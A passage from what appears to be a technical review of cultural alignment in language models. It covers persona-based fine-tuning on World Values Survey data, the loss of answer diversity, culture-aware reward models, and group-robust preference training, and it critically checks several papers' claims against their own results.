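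They then picked the five personas on which Bielik and Qwen each performed worst, ranking them by the lower end of the confidence interval so that no persona made the list by chance because it had few real respondents. Bielik's five were all American and Qwen's were all Chinese. For each persona, the training data paired WVS questions with the most common answer among real people of that description. The researchers left out every question about religion so that the models could not memorise the answer to the test question. This left 1,180 examples for Bielik and 1,003 for Qwen. Training with LoRA took less than 14 minutes on a single graphics processor.

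Bielik improved on all five of its targets, by 14% to 21%, and by 16.8% on average. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium education, the distance fell from 0.365 to 0.289. Qwen got worse on four of its five targets and barely changed on the fifth. Its average distance from its targets rose by 13.9%.

### What the average concealed

Czolgowski and Iyasele also retested the 58 personas that each model had not trained on.

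| Personas outside the training data | Bielik: change in distance | Better / worse | Qwen: change in distance | Better / worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | +0.077 (+50.2%) | 3 / 20 | +0.085 (+27.6%) | 2 / 16 |
| Slovak | −0.032 (−10.4%) | 20 / 3 | −0.001 (+1.6%) | 9 / 10 |
| American | +0.008 (+6.3%) | 6 / 6 | −0.047 (−13.5%) | 15 / 1 |
| All 58 | +0.019 | 29 / 29 | +0.012 | 26 / 27 |

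The significance test is bad at detecting redistribution, because it divides the average change by a measure of how much the changes vary. When one group loses and another gains, the average shrinks and the variation grows. The training could therefore have moved bias between groups even though, in the last row, neither average change is statistically significant (p = 0.325 for Bielik and 0.875 for Qwen, after correction for multiple tests) and Bielik improved on exactly as many personas as it got worse on.

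The five personas with Bielik's worst results are all new to the list. All are Chinese, four aged 65 or over and one aged 50 to 64. For Chinese men over 65 with little education, the distance from the human answers rose by 251% to 0.439, which is greater than for any of the American personas the researchers set out to help.

Combining the two tables gives Bielik's new average for each country, where higher is worse. The average rose from 0.173 to 0.250 for China, and fell from 0.249 to 0.217 for Slovakia and from 0.288 to about 0.277 for the United States. The gap between the best-served and worst-served countries roughly halved, mostly because the model served Chinese personas worse. The average over all 63 personas also got slightly worse, from 0.232 to 0.245. A developer who measured only how evenly the model treats countries could still report this as a success.

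### Why Bielik improved and Qwen did not

Czolgowski and Iyasele think that training pushed Bielik's answers upwards for every persona because LoRA changed the whole model, not just its representation of five American groups. That fits the results, since higher answers suit Americans and Slovaks but are wrong for most Chinese people. They also report that answers tended to get worse the further a persona's country was from the American average (a correlation of 0.57). With only three countries, though, this mostly reflects the difference between China and Slovakia.

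Their argument that Bielik learned transferable patterns of American culture from the non-religious questions is less convincing. If it had, the other American personas should have improved too, but only half did. And 20 of the 23 Slovak personas improved, although the training data contained nothing about Slovaks. Bielik may instead have just learned to give higher numbers. Training it on the same answers, shuffled between countries, would help distinguish the two explanations.

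The paper's explanation of Qwen's behavior contradicts its results. In the results section, Qwen's answers for Chinese personas rise, moving further from the human answers. According to the discussion, Qwen learns to give lower answers, but its earlier RLHF blocks them for Chinese personas and not for American ones. Lower answers would have brought Qwen closer to the Chinese respondents, since it had been answering 7 or 8 where most of them answer 1 or 2. A general upward shift explains both results more simply, since it moves Qwen further from the Chinese respondents and closer to the many Americans who answer 10.

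They blame RLHF because raters may see a low answer about God as dismissive, which would teach a model to avoid such answers. But they did not compare Qwen with a version that had no RLHF. Such resistance would also explain only why the answers failed to fall, not why they rose. Other studies show that post-training need not prevent fine-tuning from working. When Cao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on whole distributions of answers, the Instruct version started well behind the base version and finished slightly ahead.

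Czolgowski and Iyasele also suggest that a model with 4 billion weights is too small. But Cao and colleagues saw no clear trend with size between 7 and 32 billion weights, and *Aligned but Flattened*, the other September study, improved Qwen3-4B's match with survey answers. The training data seem a more likely cause. WVS scales run in different directions, so a high number can mean strong approval on one question and strong disapproval on the next. If the most common Chinese answers to the other ten-point questions were high numbers, the training may have taught Qwen to give high numbers about God as well, though nobody has tested this.

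These results come from one question, one prompt wording, three countries and two fine-tuned models, so the size of the effect could be very different for questions about trust or gender roles. Other studies have found similar effects. Jinnai's training on Japanese moral judgements cut one model's accuracy on Western ones by almost 29 points. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested debiasing methods aimed at a single kind of bias, such as race, and found that they often changed other kinds too. Religious bias showed both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations when it was not the target.

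### Personas that give the same answers

*Aligned but Flattened* used a wider test, with six models of 4 to 9 billion weights, 14 countries and 31 WVS questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and elections. For each country, the researchers took 80 real respondents and had the models answer as personas matched on region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. They then fine-tuned the models on answers from 20 other people per country.

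They calculated two scores from the same measure of similarity, S. For a question with |q| ordered options, two answers y and y′ have a similarity of

$$S(y, y') = 1 - \frac{|y - y'|}{|q| - 1}$$

If the options have no order, S is 1 when the answers are the same and 0 when they differ. The alignment score is the average similarity between the model's answer for a persona p from country c and the real person's answer,

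$$A = \mathbb{E}_{q,c,p}\left[S\big(M(q \mid p,c),\, H(q \mid p,c)\big)\right]$$

where M is the model's answer and H the human one. The diversity score compares the model's answers for two personas from different countries,

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{q,p_i,p_j}\left[1 - S\big(M(q \mid p_i,c_i),\, M(q \mid p_j,c_j)\big)\right], \quad c_i \neq c_j$$

Both scores are multiplied by 100 below. If every persona gives the same answer to a question, D is 0 for that question.

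Fine-tuning raised alignment for all six models, by between 1.7 points (Gemma 2) and 11.9 points (Mistral). Diversity fell sharply in every case.

| Model | Diversity before | After training on 14 countries | After training without the US and Australia | Options used per question, before | Options used, after (14 countries) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 2.48 | 1.07 |
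| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 2.06 | 1.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 2.31 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 2.66 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 2.39 | 1.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 2.64 | 1.19 |
| People | 37.9 | – | – | 3.61 | – |

After training, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 used barely more than one option per question across all 14 countries. Leaving out American and Australian respondents made no consistent difference, so a surplus of Western training data can't be the main cause.

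In the same study, the share of answers matching the most common human choice rose for every model after fine-tuning, from about 40% to between 46% and 58%, compared with 50% for people. The researchers conclude that fine-tuned models anchor on the majority, but some of their examples don't fit this conclusion. When asked how often they attend religious services, most of the fine-tuned models favoured the most common human answer, which 39% of people gave, but one version of Qwen3 mostly chose an option that only 6% of people gave.

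They also warn that fine-tuning harms minorities, citing a group of Nigerians whom the models already served badly. Qwen2.5's alignment with that group fell from 51.5 to 37.6. But three of the six models aligned better with the group after training on data from all 14 countries. All six got worse only when the researchers left the United States and Australia out of the training data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Western data crowds out Nigerian views.

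### Why closeness to individual answers rewards uniformity

This kind of alignment score favours a model that always gives the same answer. Suppose people in some country answer a five-point question as follows.

| Answer | Share of people | Alignment of a model that always gives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 50 |
| 2 | 10% | 60 |
| 3 | 20% | 65 |
| 4 | 10% | 60 |
| 5 | 30% | 50 |

The best single answer is 3, the median, although only 20% of people chose it. A model could instead reproduce the population's spread of answers exactly, answering 1 for 30% of its personas and so on. If it couldn't tell which persona held which view, it would score 55, the average of the last column weighted by the shares. That is ten points lower than a model that always answers 3. The Wasserstein distance gives the opposite ranking, with 0 for the exact copy and 0.35 for the model that always answers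 3.

The median wins for any set of ordered options. If a model changes its fixed answer from k to k + 1, it moves one step closer to everyone who answered above k and one step further from everyone else. Its average error therefore changes by

$$\mathbb{E}|X-(k+1)| - \mathbb{E}|X-k| = P(X \le k) - P(X > k)$$

where X is the answer of a randomly chosen person. This is negative, an improvement, as long as more than half of the people answered above k. The improvement stops at the median. Varying the answer at random can't help, because the score is then a weighted average of the scores for fixed answers, and an average can't exceed its largest member.

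For options without an order, a model that gives answer a with probability π(a), where a share p(a) of people chose it, scores

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,p(a) \le \max_a p(a)$$

The score is highest when the model always gives the most common answer. If people split 50/30/20 between three wedding dishes, a model that always names the favourite scores 50, while one that names each dish as often as people do scores 25 + 9 + 4 = 38.

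The same calculation explains a surprising failure in Ziaei's experiments. Ziaei trained Qwen 3.5 9B to match the human distribution by rewarding each answer according to how often people in that country gave it. The variation in the model's answers fell from 0.73 of the human level to 0.21. The reward used the whole distribution but scored one answer at a time, so always giving the most common answer produced the highest reward.

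This argument doesn't explain all of the flattening in *Aligned but Flattened*. The best-scoring model would still give different answers for countries whose median or most common answers differ. The models also weren't trained on the alignment score. Ideally, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes a model's probabilities match the frequencies of the training answers, but the researchers then took only each model's most probable answer. A model that correctly learned that 55% of one country and 70% of another would say yes would therefore answer yes for every persona in both countries and score 0 for diversity. Some of the diversity before training may have been noise, with small changes to the persona switching the model's answer between options that had almost equal probability.

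The researchers' explanation for one of the study's examples doesn't fit the figures. Asked how far they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of people said "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "not very much" for every persona. The researchers call "not very much" a safe middle option that stays close to most human answers. But "somewhat" would have scored higher, because an option that more than half of people choose is always both the median and the most common answer. The cause may be the training sample, which the researchers deliberately selected for varied answers. This could have changed which answer was most common.

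In Ziaei's results, a 70-billion-weight model's answers varied half as much as people's after WVS training with DPO (a ratio of 0.50, down from 0.64). Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, from 0 to 1 changed 3.7% of the answers and raised the ratio only to 0.51, so taking the most probable answer doesn't fully explain the narrow range. The ratio was 0.11 for Nigeria and between 0.70 and 0.87 for the five Western countries. Asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the model answered "never" for all 1,544 personas, although the Kenyan average is 3.44 out of 10. Many developers would want a chatbot to give that answer when speaking for itself, but a researcher using the model to simulate a Kenyan survey would get a false result.

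A persona doesn't fully determine a person's answer, so even the best possible guesses would vary less than people's answers do. Ziaei estimates that the best single guess for each persona would show about 31% of the human variation. The fine-tuned model's answers varied more than this in most countries but less in Nigeria, Kenya and Ethiopia, where they missed differences that the persona descriptions could have predicted.

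### The low-rank explanation

*Aligned but Flattened* traces the loss of diversity to the way neural networks learn. Training tends to favour simpler solutions, whose matrices have low rank, meaning they contain few independent directions. The researchers suggest that pretraining has already used most of the available directions, so fine-tuning has to fit every culture into the few that remain. The most common views produce the strongest training signal and take up those directions, so rarer views disappear.

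To check for this, they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer as a model answered each question, then pooled them over all the questions. In most settings, less than 10% of the neurons in the original set were still among the most active after training. For most models, the newly active set had less than half as many neurons as the original set, and for Qwen2.5 about a quarter as many. So the fine-tuned models did rely on a smaller and largely different set of neurons.

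This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. The number of active neurons is only a rough guide to rank, since many neurons can encode the same direction. The narrowing could also result from the flattening, because a model that gives every persona the same answer has less to compute. The researchers present the analysis as an interpretation and say it does not prove a cause. Cao and colleagues' results also count against a strict version of the explanation. They used LoRA, which restricts every change to low rank, and still halved the distance between Llama 3 8B Instruct and the human distributions. The training objective seems to matter at least as much as the rank available for learning it.

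### Training on whole distributions

The most direct remedy is to train on the whole spread of answers, as Cao and colleagues did for countries. Suh and colleagues did the same for groups within the United States. On an existing set of opinion questions, Llama 3 70B's distance from the human answers was 0.138 with the best prompt and 0.094 after training. Two samples of people from the same group differ by about 0.031, so training closed roughly two-fifths of the gap it could have closed.

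A model can match each distribution better and still differ too little between countries. In Cao and colleagues' study, the base version of Llama 3 distinguished slightly more between countries after training, while the Instruct version distinguished less. Both versions' answers still varied less from country to country than people's do.

A model can also produce a distribution of answers without further training. Ziaei asked GPT-4o for the probability of every option and then drew each persona's answer from those probabilities. This brought the answers slightly closer to the human distributions, reducing the distance from 0.63 to 0.57 on a scale that isn't normalised. But variation rose from 0.61 of the human level to 1.34, partly because the model spread its answers widely on the importance of family, where people nearly all agree. Accuracy on individual respondents fell by 12 points, partly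 because this measure penalises variety, as the worked example shows.

Another of Ziaei's fixes took a random 5% of answers from a model with no survey training. This raised the variation from 0.51 to 0.62, and from 0.13 to 0.36 for Nigeria, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Some of the restored variation may be noise rather than real differences of opinion.

### Separate adapters for different cultures

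A developer can train several sets of weight changes and choose between them, instead of applying one set to everybody. In *CuMA*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight LoRA adapters together with a router, a small component that picks two adapters for each token. The router uses the text and a description of the user, such as "a 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on WVS questions.

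| Method | Accuracy | Distance from human answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 31.7% | 0.385 |
| One LoRA adapter | 40.1% | 0.270 |
| Training all the weights | 45.5% | 0.223 |
| Eight adapters, chosen by text alone | 47.1% | 0.197 |
| Eight adapters, chosen by text and user | 50.6% | 0.188 |

Most of the advantage over a single adapter came without giving the router information about the user. Adding that information raised accuracy by 3.6 points but reduced the distance by only 0.009. Accuracy was between 48% and 54% in all nine groups of countries, so no region fell far behind. The researchers also show that their model is more decisive about each persona than one with a single adapter, and take this as a sign that it no longer averages conflicting values. The smaller distance is better evidence, because a model that has collapsed onto one stereotype per group is decisive too.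 The method also requires the user's background, which a chatbot often doesn't have.

A single adapter may be good enough for some purposes. *CoCoA* (2026) compared one adapter shared across ten language settings with ten separate ones. The shared adapter lowered one bias score from 36.4 to 17.2, about 91% of the reduction that the separate adapters achieved. On a second score, where 50 means an even balance between local and foreign references, the original model scored 43.4, the separate adapters 50.3 and the shared adapter 56.2. The shared adapter therefore reversed the direction of the original lean but left its size about the same. Interference between cultures was probably not the only cause, because separate adapters with the same default settings as the shared one also overshot, to 53.5.

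*Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) likewise gives each culture its own adapter, because CultureLLM's model for all nine cultures did worse than its single-culture models. Separate adapters keep training on one culture from changing the answers for another, but they don't restore variety within a culture. If the training data for Nigeria contains only the most common Nigerian answers, a Nigerian adapter will learn only those.

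### Protecting the groups outside the training data

Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest, but have not tested, penalising the model during training when it gets worse for personas it isn't being trained on. *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation* (2026) tests something similar. It trains a "cultural vector" for each country, an adjustment that developers can add to a pretrained model, and combines the vectors for China, Iran, Turkey and the United States. The vectors interfere with one another, perhaps more when the countries are culturally similar. To limit this, the training for one country penalises any change in the model's internal activations on examples from other countries. The penalty made the combined results more faithful to each culture but did not remove the interference. It can also protect only the cultures the developer includes.

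A broader approach tries to keep the variety that a model had after pretraining. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) separates what an answer is about, z, from how the model writes it, y. For a prompt x, the training aims at

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z Q(y \mid x, z)\,R(z \mid x)$$

where R is the mix of content in the pretraining data and Q is the way a post-trained model would write each kind of answer. A chatbot could then describe weddings as clearly as its fine-tuning examples do, while choosing between kinds of wedding as often as the original corpus did. That would counter the narrowing but leave the original bias in place, because a corpus that mostly describes Western weddings would still supply the proportions.

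A prompt may not restore the variety that training removes. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) finds that heavier post-training makes a model's answers harder to steer with information in the prompt. A model whose answers have narrowed may therefore also change them less when a user names a country.

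## Preference training designed to serve several cultures

RLHF can only reinforce differences that its reward model detects. If the reward model gives the same score to a Thai custom and a Vietnamese one, training on its scores won't teach a chatbot which custom belongs to which country.

### What reward models can recognise

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* introduces CARB, a test of whether reward models can pick out the answer that suits a culture. It has 8,576 questions covering ten cultures, each in its own language, on everyday knowledge, values, safety and idioms. Each question has four answers, only one of them right, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers produced the right answers by giving strong language models reference material on the relevant culture. For the wrong answers, they supplied material that didn't match the question,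 so a wrong answer can still be fluent and plausible.

Qwen3-235B, a general chat model that the researchers used as a judge, had the highest average, at 76.5%. The best conventional reward model, which outputs only a score, averaged 73.0%. Qwen3's results ranged from 69.9% in Arabic to 83.4% in German. All the reward models did well on safety. The values domain, which used questions from the World Values Survey (WVS), was the hardest, and its scores varied the most across cultures.

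CARB scores also predicted how well models performed after being trained with different reward models. The researchers used GRPO to train the same 8-billion-weight chat model separately with each of 17 reward models, then tested the results on three multilingual sets of cultural questions. On each set, differences in CARB score accounted for more than 60% of the variation in performance, while scores on M-RewardBench, a translated test of general ability, accounted for less than 10%. Ryan and colleagues found no such link for Starling, perhaps because its training prompts never covered the subject they tested, whereas the prompts in the CARB experiment were at least multilingual.

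### Scoring by language or country label

A reward model can pick the right answer for the wrong reason, such as the answer naming the country. To test for this, the researchers took 100 questions each on Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture and altered the answers in four ways. They changed the central cultural fact, removed any mention of the culture, translated the answer into another language, or rephrased it. Only the first change makes a right answer wrong, so it should affect the model's score most.

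The best reward models passed this test. The weaker models' scores depended more on the language, label or wording than on the fact, so a chatbot trained on those scores could learn to mention the country more often without getting its customs right.

The researchers' remedy, Think-as-Locals, trains a judging model to write down what a good answer should contain in the culture concerned before it compares the answers. The training reward is +1 for a correct verdict or −1 for a wrong one, plus a term for how much the written criteria raise the probability of the correct verdict. Criteria that sound knowledgeable but don't help the model decide therefore earn nothing extra. The table gives scores on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of both tests.

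| Judging model | CARB before | CARB after | M-RewardBench before | M-RewardBench after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.6 | 78.8 | 77.1 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 63.6 | 82.1 | 80.4 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.4 | 84.3 | 86.0 | 89.5 |

After training, the 7-billion-parameter model did better on CARB than the much larger Qwen3-235B, which scored 76.0 on the same three languages without this training. Most of the gain probably comes from the training data. Retraining RM-R1, a rival reasoning model of the same size, on the same data raised its CARB score from 54.6 to 75.5, which leaves about three points for the new method. The method also made the scores the model assigns depend more on cultural facts and less on surface features, especially when the model wrote out its criteria.

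### Protecting the smaller group

Even if a reward model captures every culture's preferences, its developers must decide whose preferences count when a prompt names no culture. Ordinary training averages over the raters. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured how this averaging affects a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different tastes, trained one reward model on all the raters' choices, and varied the sizes of the groups.

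| Majority to minority | Accuracy on majority's choices | Accuracy on minority's choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even when majority raters outnumbered minority raters by only two to one, the reward model predicted the minority's choices slightly less accurately than a coin toss. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much a group loses when everyone shares one reward model. The bound rises as the group's share of the raters shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive.

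Their alternative gives each group its own reward model. Let F_u(π) be the average reward that group u's model gives to the answers of chatbot π, and let η_u be the group's share of the raters. Training on the average looks for

$$\max_\pi \sum_u \eta_u F_u(\pi)$$

while MaxMin-RLHF looks for

$$\max_\pi \min_u F_u(\pi)$$

In both cases developers subtract the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model, but the example below leaves this penalty out. Suppose 80% of raters belong to group 1 and 20% to group 2, and a chatbot can suggest three wedding menus.

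| Menu | Group 1's score | Group 2's score | Weighted average | Lower of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 |

Training for the highest average score makes the model suggest menu A every time, while training for the worst-off group makes it suggest menu C. Without menu C, the second objective would make the model suggest A and B equally often, for a score of 6 in both groups. A fifth of the raters would then determine half the suggestions. A group of 2% would have the same influence, because the objective ignores group size.

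The algorithm doesn't need to know in advance who belongs to which group:

1. It assigns each rater to whichever reward model best predicts that person's choices.
2. It retrains each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups settle.
3. It finds the group whose reward model gives the chatbot's current answers the lowest average score.
4. It updates the chatbot to raise that group's score, then checks again which group is worst off.

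After four rounds, the first two steps had sorted all 60 simulated raters correctly. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tülu 2 7B on three pairs of groups and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original model. By the minority's standards, the MaxMin models won 56% to 60% of comparisons. Models trained with a single reward model, based on ten majority raters for each minority rater, won 45% to 46%. The majority did no worse under MaxMin. But a single reward model trained on equal numbers from both groups came within three percentage points of MaxMin for two of the three minorities, so recruiting raters more evenly achieves much of the benefit. The test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the results.

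The method has a weakness that these experiments don't address. Comparisons between answers determine the differences between a reward model's scores but not their overall level, so adding 5 to all of group 2's scores in the menu example would fit its raters' choices equally well. But the chatbot would then suggest menu A about five times in eight and menu C the rest of the time, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

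Group-robust preference optimisation avoids this problem by comparing losses. It needs no separate reward model and looks for

$$\min_\pi \max_u L_u(\pi)$$

where L_u is the loss on group u's comparisons, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the choices the group made. (Papers also abbreviate this method as GRPO, but it is unrelated to the GRPO used in the CARB experiment.) The loss depends only on differences between answers, so it has no arbitrary level. It does depend on how far a group's members agree with one another. If a group splits evenly on every comparison, its average loss can't fall below log 2, or 0.69, while a unanimous group's can approach zero. Training may therefore concentrate on a divided group that no model could predict.

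Both objectives produce one compromise for everybody. That may suit a user who names no country, but it doesn't suit a Mexican user who asks for a Mexican answer. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to group-robust optimisation and builds a separate reward model for each country instead.

### One reward model per country

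Their method, SCPO, uses PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries talked to language models, often about controversial subjects, and scored the answers. Oh and colleagues took seven countries: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They left out the United States and Britain because they regard those countries' opinions as the majority view. For each country, the method works as follows:

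1. A "global" reward model, trained on broad preference data, scores both answers in every comparison made by the country's raters.
2. A filter keeps a comparison only if the global model gives the raters' choice a probability below a threshold, such as 0.5. This removes preferences that the global model already has.
3. Each remaining comparison gets a weight, which is smaller the more strongly the global model disagrees with the raters.
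4. A copy of the global model trains on the weighted comparisons and becomes the country's reward model.

The weight is

$$W = \min\left(1,\; e^{(r(y_+) - r(y_-))/\beta}\right)$$

where r is the global model's score, y₊ the answer the raters preferred and y₋ the one they rejected. With β at 1, W is simply the global model's odds in favour of the raters' choice, up to a maximum of 1. One South African asked whether rich people control the government and preferred an answer that called the topic complex to one that said certain wealthy people have significant influence. The global model scored the answers −0.34 and 1.06, so the comparison gets a weight of e to the power of −1.4, or 0.25.

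Oh and colleagues reason that a mild disagreement with the global model is likely to reflect a real cultural difference, while an extreme one may come from a careless rater or an offensive answer. Their own examples show that an extreme disagreement can also come from a bad global model. In one, a Canadian asked how to start learning Japanese in old age. The global model gave −1.5 to an encouraging answer and 4.75 to one that began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language", as if the chatbot were the user. The Canadian sensibly preferred the encouraging answer, but SCPO gives that preference a weight of about 0.002.

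The table shows how often reward models built on a small model from the OpenAssistant project agreed with raters outside the training data.

| Training | All comparisons, seven countries | All comparisons, Mexico | Comparisons where raters and global model disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 51.6% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the country's data | 62.1% | 60.9% | 27.4% |
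| Filter only | 46.9% | 52.9% | 63.0% |
| SCPO | 62.7% | 67.7% | 40.6% |
| SCPO, tuned settings | 63.4% | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Oh and colleagues report gains of up to 7 points over ordinary fine-tuning, but only Mexico gained that much. The average gain was 1.3 points with tuned settings and 0.6 without. When they started from Tülu 3, a larger and more recent reward model, the full method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning (61.4% against 62.9%). The method's clearer advantage is that it needs less data. The tuned version used 58% of the comparisons, and training on a random selection of the same size, weighted the same way, gave a score 3.5 points lower.

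The last column covers cases where a country's raters disagreed with the global model. In those cases, tuned SCPO, the best version, matched the raters 28.7% of the time, hardly more than ordinary fine-tuning did. Oh and colleagues don't aim for a high figure here, since a model that matches the raters every time may be learning their mistakes and most extreme views. But a reward model that usually disagrees with a country's raters in these cases has learned little of what makes their preferences distinctive.

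On GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions, the match with national opinion rose by about 9 points in Chile, Mexico and Canada and fell slightly in Australia. Oh and colleagues tested only these four countries, which they chose partly because SCPO had done best there on PRISM. They compared the results with the global model and another group-preference method, but not with ordinary fine-tuning. They tested only reward models, so it isn't known whether a chatbot trained with them would serve people in these countries better.

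### Comparing algorithms on survey answers

In *ACE-Align*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared several training algorithms on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in 14 countries. They trained it on WVS answers and had it respond as personas defined by country and one to four other attributes (sex, education, urban or rural residence, and marital status). Their score is 100 times the usual alignment score. With one attribute besides country, the original model averaged 81.25. DPO raised this by 0.3 points and GRPO by 2.6, while PPO lowered it by 0.8.

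The averages conceal a large difference between countries. These are the scores for personas with two attributes.

| Training | Egypt | Ethiopia | Nigeria | Average of the other 11 countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.9 | 74.1 | 77.0 | 83.1 |
| DPO | 74.7 | 75.8 | 78.5 | 83.0 |
| PPO | 72.2 | 73.7 | 76.1 | 81.9 |
| GRPO | 81.2 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 83.5 |
| ACE-Align | 85.2 | 79.2 | 84.7 | 86.6 |

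GRPO raised scores for the three African countries by 8 to 11 points and for the other 11 countries by an average of 0.4, with Mexico losing 3.4. The two groups had different tests, so this gap may not mean that GRPO helps the worst-served countries most. Luo and colleagues tested the African countries on a held-out fifth of the WVS, the same survey as the training data, and the other 11 on the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a separate survey that doesn't cover the three African countries in comparable form.

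Luo and colleagues' own method, ACE-Align, raised scores for the 11 non-African countries by 3.5 points on the ISSP but by 9.0 on held-out WVS data, slightly more than the average African gain of 8.4. The apparent African advantage therefore disappears when all countries are compared on the same survey. Luo and colleagues do not report this comparison for DPO or GRPO.

The comparison isn't purely between algorithms either, because each one had a different target. PPO's reward for an answer was the share of people who gave it, which favours always giving the most common answer, as in Ziaei's experiment. The DPO pairs showed which of two answers was more common but not by how much. For GRPO, the reward was roughly

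$$r(y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{human}}(y)}{p_{\text{model}}(y)}$$

where p_model is the share of the model's own sampled answers. This is positive for answers that the model gives less often than people do and negative for those it gives too often, so it pushes the model towards the whole distribution. GRPO's advantage may come from this reward rather than from the algorithm. It also didn't carry over to Qwen3-8B, where the untrained model averaged 78.7 and both DPO and GRPO ended slightly lower, at 78.3 and 78.4.

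ACE-Align uses no preference pairs. It first trains the model on each persona's most common answer. It then changes one attribute of the persona at a time, such as rural to urban, and trains the model's answers to shift as real people's do. On the ISSP, it reduced the gap between richer and poorer countries from 2.5 points to 0.9. Results improved for both groups, and more for the poorer countries. In the experiment with Bielik, by contrast, a similar gap narrowed mostly because the model got worse for Chinese personas.

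### Norms in 22 Arab countries

Surveys contain little about how to behave at a business meeting or a funeral. Liang, Orel and colleagues released ArabPref with their paper *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026). It has 31,060 training pairs in English and Modern Standard Arabic. Each pair contrasts a preferred behaviour with a discouraged one for a single member of the 22-member Arab League.

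They compared SFT and DPO with KTO, a method that learns from answers individually labelled good or bad instead of compared in pairs. The table gives results after training on ArabPref together with the Arabic part of CARE, the dataset by Guo and colleagues. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness, general quality and literacy, and each figure is the average of the three scores.

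| Model | Test language | No training | SFT | DPO | KTO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 3.40 | 4.04 | 3.91 | 3.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arabic | 3.15 | 3.26 | 3.69 | 3.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | English | 3.69 | 4.58 | 4.18 | 4.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Arabic | 3.98 | 3.57 | 4.25 | 4.47 |
| Jais 7B (adapted for Arabic) | English | 3.74 | 4.62 | 4.60 | 3.86 |
| Jais 7B (adapted for Arabic) | Arabic | 3.54 | 4.43 | 4.34 | 3.92 |

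No method was best for every model in both languages. SFT did best in English for all three models, but it made Qwen worse in Arabic, mainly because Qwen's literacy score fell from 3.98 to 2.60. DPO was best only for Llama in Arabic, but it improved every model in both languages, so it is the safer choice on this evidence.

Liang and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions whose wrong answers include customs from other Arab countries. Gains on these were smaller. DPO on both datasets raised Qwen from 63.3% to 68.6% in English and from 57.6% to 58.7% in Arabic, and Jais from 39.4% to 43.1% in Arabic. The training evidently did more to raise GPT-4o's ratings of the models' answers than to teach the models to tell one Arab country's customs from another's. Larger models still do much better without this training; Qwen3.6-Plus, for example, scored 80.5% in English and 76.5% in Arabic.

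### Insults aimed at particular cultures

Preference training can also aim to reduce harmful answers about a culture. In *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) wrote provocative questions about 11 cultures, such as how Bengalis exploit the poor. Their general questions change only the culture's name, while their local ones draw on subjects that are sensitive in each culture. They trained three models with DPO and ORPO and measured the share of answers that GPT-4 and a safety classifier judged harmful, with human experts settling disagreements.

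| Model | Questions | Before | After DPO | After ORPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi 4B | general | 9.3% | 32.6% | 3.1% |
| Phi 4B | local | 35.6% | 56.4% | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B | general | 17.7% | 14.7% | 3.1% |
| Mistral 7B | local | 72.0% | 38.7% | 2.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | general | 36.1% | 11.6% | 1.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | local | 35.0% | 14.1% | 2.2% |

ORPO nearly eliminated harmful answers, while DPO made Phi much worse. In longer conversations with gradually more provocative questions, however, DPO reduced Phi's harmful answers to the general questions from 35.4% to 4.8%. Banerjee and colleagues' headline result is a fall from 71.96% to 3.07% for Mistral, but the first figure is for the local questions and the second is for the general ones. On the local questions alone, the rate fell from 71.96% to 2.35%, so the mistake slightly understates the improvement.

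ORPO may work better than DPO because it includes ordinary SFT on the preferred answers, which teaches the model directly what a safe reply looks like. This is more likely than the paper's explanation, that ORPO penalises the rejected answer and DPO doesn't, because DPO also lowers the rejected answer's probability relative to the preferred one.

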